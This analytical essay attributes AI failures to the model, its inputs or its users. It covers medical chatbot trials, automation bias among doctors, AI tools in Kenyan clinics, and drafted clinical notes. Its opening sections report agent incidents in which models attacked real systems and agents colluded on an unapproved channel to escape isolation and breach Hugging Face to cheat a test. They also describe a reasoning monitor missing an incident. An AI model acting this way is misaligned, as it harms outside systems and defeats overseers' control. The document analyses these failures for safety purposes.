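Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The wrong information in its instructions therefore only partly explains its behavior.

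Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. The missing information mattered more in this case, although a careful tester would have checked before attacking.

An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, and in July Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign. But the model carried on in most of the reruns. An investigator with only the original record would have thought the model more cautious than it was, which is a problem for judging any model from one incident.

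The experiments also show how an agent's earlier output can distort its later judgement. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding text. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system than the original agent, which had spent many hours reasoning that everything was simulated.

Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 scenario and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Since the environment was the same, the difference is good evidence that the model matters. The percentages may not apply outside the simulation, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

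The people who set up the tests still bear some responsibility. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as planned. An outside company, Irregular, built all of these environments. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also reached real systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular's chief executive said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and mentioned time pressure.

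The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to a problem in the supply of tests rather than four separate model failures. The shared supplier explains how models from competing companies got internet access, but not why Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that its surroundings were real.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's main incident is harder to attribute to an open connection, because its agents broke through the controls meant to isolate them. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and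 Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

The findings support the view that the agents' conduct was itself a fault. The instructions made clear which method the agents should use. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help them and the other agents cheat on the test. Of the 533 agents active on the channel during the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

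OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the behaviour as misaligned and names four patterns: seeking a high score by unintended means, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits parts of its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in the tests. A tendency learned in training is part of the model under both the narrow and the wide boundary.

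The tasks also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the channel. Giving an agent a task it cannot complete is a fault of the input stage, though a well-behaved agent would report failure. The agents were also trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scoring software did not perform, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

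OpenAI staff also failed to pass on warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed some of the unapproved communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realize how significant the agents' communication was, and testing resumed on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later. As at Kenwood, some people had information that could have prevented the harm, but the people making the later decisions did not use it.

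IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. The account by Wijk and colleagues differs partly because they had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Their remit excluded safeguards, OpenAI's response and the origins of the behaviour in training.

The investigators' evidence has other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To read most of this material, they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its analysis and expect others remain. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and could take weeks or months.

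Other OpenAI incidents did not require an escape. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had found further misbehaviour on outside websites by agents that had permission to use the web. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes more than 15,000 edits that agents reportedly made to a German programming wiki, which OpenAI called a "misalignment" event. Better isolation would not have prevented these incidents, because the agents were supposed to be online, but allowing them to read pages and not edit them might have.

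The press has tended to simplify the companies' explanations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and impossible tasks. Both companies also write at length about faults in their models' behaviour.

### Will the model's share of failures rise?

One prediction is that models will cause a larger share of failures as agents take over more steps. This is partly true by definition, so a rising share would not show that agents were less reliable than the people they replaced. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which goes wrong once in 100 jobs. If a model does one step and people do the other nine, the model causes 10 per cent of the failures. If an agent does nine steps as reliably as the people did, it causes 90 per cent, but the total number of failures stays the same.

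Nobody appears to have measured what share of these failures comes from the model itself in practice. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts that users had posted on X. Cases rose roughly fivefold in six months, faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so publicity probably does not explain the whole rise. Greater use of agents could explain much of it. The study did not count failures caused by bad permissions or careless users, so it cannot show whether the model's share of all failures grew.

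METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation. It grades incidents by how far an agent overreached or deceived people, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld more serious ones. Trout and colleagues argue that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability and that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. This is a reason to worry about how much harm occurs, but it doesn't show how much of that harm comes from models and how much from their surroundings. The lower rates for Anthropic's newer models suggest that the model's contribution could also fall.

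The opposing prediction is that permissions and isolation will matter more, because an agent's error can take effect before anyone sees it. The three deletions fit this prediction well. If Replit's agent had only suggested deleting the database, Lemkin could have refused. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison of the two remedies. In the simulated scenario, the rate of harmful actions fell from 80 per cent with Mythos 5 to 30 per cent with a newer model, so replacing the model would have prevented about five in eight of them. Effective isolation would have prevented all harm to outside systems.

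That comparison assumes that the isolation holds, and the Hugging Face case shows why this is a weakness. A persistent model with strong security skills may find a way out, so how well the barrier works depends partly on how the model behind it behaves. Monitoring can have a similar weakness. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads models' reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken assessment that nothing was real. Other safeguards, including those on Anthropic's public models, would have blocked the attack.

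The evidence for both predictions comes mainly from incidents that somebody thought worth investigating, and the most detailed investigations concern security tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Records from ordinary work would be more informative. For instance, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could test this by comparing outages per thousand changes made by Kiro and by engineers with the same permissions, with and without a second person's approval. Its public statement on the outage doesn't include these figures.

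## Experiments that hold the model fixed and study the user

Experiments can show how often people get less from a model than it could have given them, which incident records can't, because incidents come to light only when something goes wrong. Researchers put the same questions to a model alone and to people using it, then score both sets of answers. The model is the same in both tests, so a large gap between the scores must arise in the exchange between person and model. In a British experiment of this kind, three language models alone named a relevant illness in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. More than half of that loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant illness.

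### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each scenario gave the symptoms, a brief description of the patient's life and a medical history, including irrelevant details.

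Participants imagined that they were the patient, at home, and chose which health service they needed on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named any condition on their combined list.

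The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario with the same two questions.

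The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The chatbot users named one less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which implies a rate of about 48 per cent at most for the control group.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right service. Fewer than 44.2 per cent of the answers in each chatbot group were right, and 43 per cent were right across the whole study. Bean and colleagues' conclusion in their online summary that "people are better off not using chatbots" is fair for naming conditions, but the results for choosing a service don't support it.

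The models alone were much weaker at choosing a service than at naming a condition. GPT-4o chose correctly in 64.7 per cent of cases, Command R+ in 55.5 per cent and Llama 3 in 48.8 per cent, an average of 56.3 per cent. The exchange with users added at least 12 percentage points to the models' own error rate of 43.7 per cent, though for Llama 3 the gap between the model and its users could be due to chance. The exchange therefore explains most of the failures to name a condition, but the models' own errors explain most of the wrong choices of service, which matter more for a patient's safety.

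The experiment leaves out faults in the serving software. When the connection to two of the models timed out, the researchers replaced the 98 affected participants, who in ordinary use would have had no answer.

### Where the right condition was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for every condition the models had mentioned. This separates the loss that occurred before the model gave a good answer from the loss between that answer and the participant's choice. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages. The results for participants are upper limits, so the losses in the last row are minimums.

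| Relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| Named by the participant at the end | <34.5% | <34.5% | <34.5% | <34.5% |
| Lost before the model's answer (points) | 29.0 | 32.2 | 17.6 | 26.3 |
| Lost after the model's answer (points) | >31.2 | >32.5 | >38.7 | >34.1 |

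On average, at least 56 per cent of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The true figure is probably higher, because some participants may have named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned, and these successes partly offset the cases in which others ignored a correct suggestion.

The scoring makes the total loss look somewhat larger than it was. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, whereas a model answering alone could list several and needed only one to match. Part of the gap may therefore come from shorter lists rather than worse judgement.

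Still, participants chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7 per cent were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

### Faults on both sides

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these participants added more symptoms later, in reply to a question or unprompted. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

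Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to cover. Another participant held back information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another case, a model gave both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

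In the most serious example, two participants given the scenario of bleeding on the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Thirty transcripts are too few to establish how common each fault was, but they show that both the participants and the models contributed to the loss. In at least one case, a participant reached the right answer after correcting a model that had misunderstood the symptoms.

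### Should the model have asked?

One objection to blaming users for incomplete messages, which Bean and colleagues accept, is that asking for missing facts is part of giving medical advice. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and a model that advises the public needs the same skill. The models working alone never had to ask, because they received every fact at once.

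*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measured how much difference a chatbot's questions make. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people in the United States described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots. All five used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different standing instructions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four gathered more information first, two by covering the standard topics of a medical interview and two by choosing their own questions.

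The researchers could check the results for 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. They counted a chatbot as correct if its five suggestions included that diagnosis. The four chatbots that asked more questions were on average 27.57 per cent more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and each of the four was also more accurate than it individually. The two that asked about standard topics had a combined accuracy of 77.5 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent for the two that chose their own questions, but this difference could be due to chance.

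Breda and colleagues do not specify whether 27.57 per cent is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The chatbot that let the user lead would have scored roughly 59 per cent in the first case and 47 per cent in the second, so the improvement is large either way.

The same network can therefore be good or bad at collecting facts, depending on its instructions. Poor questioning is a fault of the model stage if that stage includes standing instructions. If the stage includes only the trained network, the fault lies partly with the developer who wrote the instructions, although a better network might ask without being told to. In both cases, users are not to blame for all of the first part of the loss. Some of the advice was also bad given the facts the model had. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis, however it began, so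 advising someone to lie down was a model error.

Out of every 100 cases in the British experiment, on average, the models alone would have missed the condition in 5, and incomplete or mishandled conversations added 26 failures. At least 34 more cases failed after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Even if the first 31 failures are all attributed to the model, those 34 are still 52 per cent of the total.

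Some of those 34 may be the model's fault as well. Naming two possible illnesses is not much help to someone with no medical training if the model does not make clear which is more likely or what to do. The split therefore shows where the loss occurred, but not who should have prevented it. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' suggestions and not what people concluded from them, so their study cannot help with the second part.

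### Pretending to be ill

Another objection is that Bean's participants were acting out written scenarios. Bean and colleagues chose this design to avoid putting sick people at risk, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the stress and urgency of a real illness. Participants also received only £2.25 each, so they had less reason to persist than someone in pain.

It is hard to say whether acting as a patient makes people look better or worse at using a chatbot. Asked whether the pain gets worse with movement, a person who is ill can move and find out, while an actor can only check the written scenario. But the scenario sets out all the important symptoms in one place, and no real patient has such a list.

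Breda's experiment largely meets the objection for the first part of the loss. Its participants had real symptoms, and the chatbots still did worse when they let the user decide what to mention. However, the participants were volunteers who used a Fitbit app, only 9 per cent of them reported a diagnosis, and some may have reported it wrongly. A second sample of 1,509 people from the general population gave similar accuracy, 72.6 per cent compared with 77.7 per cent.

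There is less evidence from real patients about the second part. The consumers who took a normal heart rhythm to mean a healthy heart were having heart attacks, so people can misread a correct output even when they are seriously ill, but how often they do so is unknown. Clinics that have changed how a tool delivers its advice are a better source on this than any role-played scenario.

### Do newer models close the gap?

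All three models in the British experiment date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues were unsure whether this would help users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without human users. They reused the 60 cases from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in which a consumer health chatbot recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. With the original exam-style prompts, the newer models chose an acceptable level of urgency in 81.8 per cent of all cases. Bean's models, tested without users, scored 56.3 per cent, but on different cases, and 24 of the 60 cases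 used with the newer models allowed either of two answers.

The result for emergencies depended heavily on the form of the answer. In the original format, where the models had to choose one of four letters, they recommended too little urgency in 17 per cent of responses to the four emergency cases. When patients' messages were rewritten in everyday language, the figure was 50 per cent if the models answered in prose and 21 per cent if they answered with a letter. All the prose answers judged not urgent enough recommended seeing a doctor the same day.

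Prose answers also left more for the patient to do. In 60 per cent of them, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report. This is often sensible, and a doctor on the telephone might do the same. But it leaves the decisive step to the patient, and a single-message test cannot show whether they would take it. Better medical knowledge in the model may therefore do little to reduce the larger part of the loss in the British experiment.

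Simulated patients are cheaper than human participants but are not a good substitute for them. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also struggled with different scenarios than people did. Exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded with the matching scenario.

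This weakens a more reassuring result. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models using only simulated patients and found that conversation alone changed accuracy by no more than six points. Accuracy fell markedly only when the patients gave biased accounts of their illness.

A Chinese trial has a design closer to Bean's. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists it as completed. According to Syfrah, another trial-listing site, members of the public read one of 48 short cases, guessed what was wrong, and then used either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine before answering again. Recording the first guess improves on the British design because it lets researchers measure how often people abandon a correct answer after using the tool.

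### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Even doctors, who should be better than the public at judging a model's suggestions, can do worse with a model than it does alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases, with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, *AI Consilium* (2026) reports, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

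These trials mostly measure doctors' failure to use good advice. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which doctors follow bad advice. The most direct way to measure it is to plant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did this in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

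| Result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, they lowered reasoning scores on the altered cases by about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70 per cent in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably even larger.

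The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

An earlier experiment with mammograms found a much bigger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

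How a tool presents its advice also seems to affect whether doctors reject it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with citations. Any errors in the AI answers were the model's own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and 37 of them improved. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so these doctors came much closer to the model's performance than Bean's participants did.

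In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. When doctors thought that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Part of this difference may arise because doctors who already find an answer convincing are more inclined to judge that a citation supports it. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, so they cannot separate this effect from the citations' influence on the doctors.

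Estimates of automation bias vary widely, partly because studies divide by different totals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, reports that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. In Chanda's data, doctors gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong, or 35 per cent. Dividing the same 17 by all 736 decisions gives 2 per cent. The higher figure measures how well doctors protect patients from the model's errors. The lower one measures how often that protection fails across all decisions, so it also depends on how often the model is wrong.

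Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, so doctors were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale. But this test would probably miss cases where doctors accepted a few wrong suggestions among many sound ones, and the trials with planted errors suggest that doctors are most vulnerable to those.

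## Field studies of AI tools in hospitals and policing

In a field study, researchers observe a tool in ordinary use and record its uses whether or not anything goes wrong. They can then calculate failures per visit or per alert, which they can't do from device reports, news databases and most company records because these don't record total uses. In Kenyan clinics with an AI adviser, physicians found potentially harmful advice in 8 per cent of the visits they reviewed. In 25 per cent, clinicians kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice from the model. Field studies can also detect harm that occurs without a wrong output. In Chicago, police busy with alerts from a gunshot detector took longer to reach people who had called for help.

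### Harmful advice and ignored advice

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024, Penda added an AI Consult button to its electronic records. Pressing it sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, which returned possible diagnoses, tests and treatments.

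In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had used the button to consult the model. They compared the clinician's first notes, the model's reply and the final notes, so they could separate bad advice from a clinician's failure to reject it, which few field studies do.

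| What the reviewers found | Visits | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave potentially harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| The clinician did not act on the harmful advice | 48 | 3.3% |
| Some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| The model's advice removed or reduced a risk in the first notes | 118 | 8.0% |
| The clinician kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 | 24.6% |

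The clinicians stopped 42 per cent of the harmful advice. Ignored advice was more than five times as common as harmful advice that reached the final notes. But the 362 risks came from the clinicians' own plans and would have existed without the tool, so they are missed benefits rather than harm caused by AI. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the model's advice.

Clinicians seem to have followed harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. Harmful advice reached the final notes in 58 per cent of cases, whereas helpful advice reduced a risk in 118 of 480 cases, or 25 per cent (the paper gives 22 per cent). A later audit of the most serious cases weakens this comparison. Many of these cases were matters of judgement, and most involved an omission, such as advice that endorsed a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Clinicians can follow such advice without changing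 anything, but they usually have to revise a plan to follow helpful advice.

Some of the model's errors began with its input. The reviewers rated 23 per cent of the first notes as inadequate or in need of significant improvement. In one case the model read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Either a clearer note or a model that interpreted local abbreviations correctly would have prevented this.

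The 7.8 per cent figure may not hold for visits in general. Clinicians used the tool in only 47 per cent of consultations and may have saved it for harder cases. The study had no comparison group, and several of its authors worked for Penda, which also recruited the reviewers.

### The same model with different alerts

In January 2025, Penda kept GPT-4o as the model but replaced the button with a version that ran automatically whenever a clinician finished part of the record. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell offered optional advice. A red alert was a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

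Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians. For the others, the software ran invisibly and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits. These physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool.

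In the main period, March and April, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The published figures imply that about 49 per cent of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57 per cent without it.

The tool had achieved much less in February. Clinicians who could see the red alerts left about as many unresolved as clinicians who could not. Penda's managers then began to track each clinician's unresolved alerts and show clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. Experienced users coached the others, in part on writing their notes during the visit. Some clinicians had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the wrong medicine.

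| Measure | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors (95% interval) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Reduction in treatment errors (95% interval) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |
| Reduction in errors in ordering tests (95% interval) | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Visits with an unresolved red alert, with the tool | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
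| Visits with an unresolved red alert, without the tool | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |

The trained network did not change, so it cannot explain the improvement. But coaching was not the only change. During the first month, engineers had also rewritten the model's instructions to reduce needless alerts, and had cut the average response time to under three seconds after many clinics found the tool too slow. Under the wide boundary, part of the improvement therefore belongs to the model stage.

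The improvement in care is also less certain than it looks in the table. Based on the published intervals, a difference this large between the two periods would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time for treatment errors and 18 per cent for diagnostic errors. The fall in unresolved alerts is more convincing, because the rate barely changed among clinicians without the tool. But clinicians knew that managers were watching this number, and they could sometimes clear an alert by writing a fuller note. Their notes did become longer. Since the physicians judged care from the notes alone, some of the apparent improvement may have been in record-keeping.

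Staff filed seven safety reports about patients whose clinicians had the tool, out of 20,589 visits. In three, the tool raised an alert that might have prevented or reduced the harm, but the clinician did not see it or did not act on it. In another three, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In the last, the notes lacked the necessary information. Three failures therefore occurred at the use stage, three at the model stage and one at the input stage, which are too few to establish a pattern.

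One of the three patients whose alerts had no effect was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, who died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending extra oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the ones for this child.

### A trial that measured patients' recovery

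Better notes help patients only if they lead to better care. About a week later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the tool group and 4.3 per cent in the other group still felt no better, a difference that Korom and colleagues found was not significant. About 60 per cent of patients had no follow-up data.

A randomised trial of almost the same tool began at Penda four days after that study ended. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients and lost track of fewer than 1 per cent. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the tool group and 2.0 per cent in the control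 group.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the researchers had randomised clinicians rather than patients. The two groups' patients were split differently between the clinics, so the raw percentages partly reflected differences between the clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the tool group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088.

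The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Its control group may also have performed unusually well, because it probably included some clinicians who had used the tool in Korom's earlier study. In that study, about half of Penda's clinicians had the tool for over two months, and the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the start fell from 45 to 35 per cent, apparently because they learned from earlier alerts.

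Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases, 17 times the number in which they considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate.

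That ratio exaggerates the clinicians' share of all failures, because the sample contained only visits in which the model had raised an alert. If the model overlooked a dangerous prescription and showed a green tick, that visit could not be among the 1,000. Unlike Penda's earlier campaign, the trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, so it cannot show how much patients would have gained if clinicians had followed good advice more often.

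### Notes drafted by AI

Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note also relies on the doctor to correct the draft before signing it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used such software for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts, and 19 (5.3 per cent) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft, for example, included an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan.

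The software's supplier had editing records for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of them (14.9 per cent) unchanged. At that rate, if unedited drafts were as likely as others to contain a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered patients' records with one. The true number could be lower, because physicians may leave a draft alone when it is correct, or higher, because a physician can edit one sentence and miss an error in the next. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study were volunteers who rated drafts from their own consultations, so the 5.3 per cent excludes any errors they overlooked.

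Doctors do correct substantive mistakes in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 consultations and found that clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as test orders, symptoms and prescriptions. But edits show only the errors that somebody caught. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors directly by running the same 142 consultations through three commercial products. They confirmed 618 errors in 565 notes but did not measure how many a doctor would have removed.

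*From authoring to editing* argues that published research on these tools does not establish whether doctors review the drafts properly, or at all. Researchers could find out by comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note for each consultation, much as the Kenyan reviewers compared notes from before and after the model's advice.

### Older tools in new places

Two earlier field studies found problems that had not appeared in developers' tests. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited eleven Thai clinics to observe a Google tool that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and interviewed the nurses who used it. Many of the photographs were too poor for the tool to grade, which was a failure at the input stage. Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than grading it unreliably, but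 it leaves the nurse and patient without a result.

When Thailand's national screening programme tested a system of this kind, patients with ungradable photographs were among those who needed a referral. Regional specialists also reread every photograph to protect patients from the system's mistakes, which reduced the time the system saved the specialists.

Epic, a company that makes electronic health records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. It found that the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to Becker's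 Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

This was partly a failure of the model itself. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A model that learns to predict which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis may be poor at predicting who will develop it, even when its inputs are correct. This fault is in the training data, and therefore in the model under either boundary.

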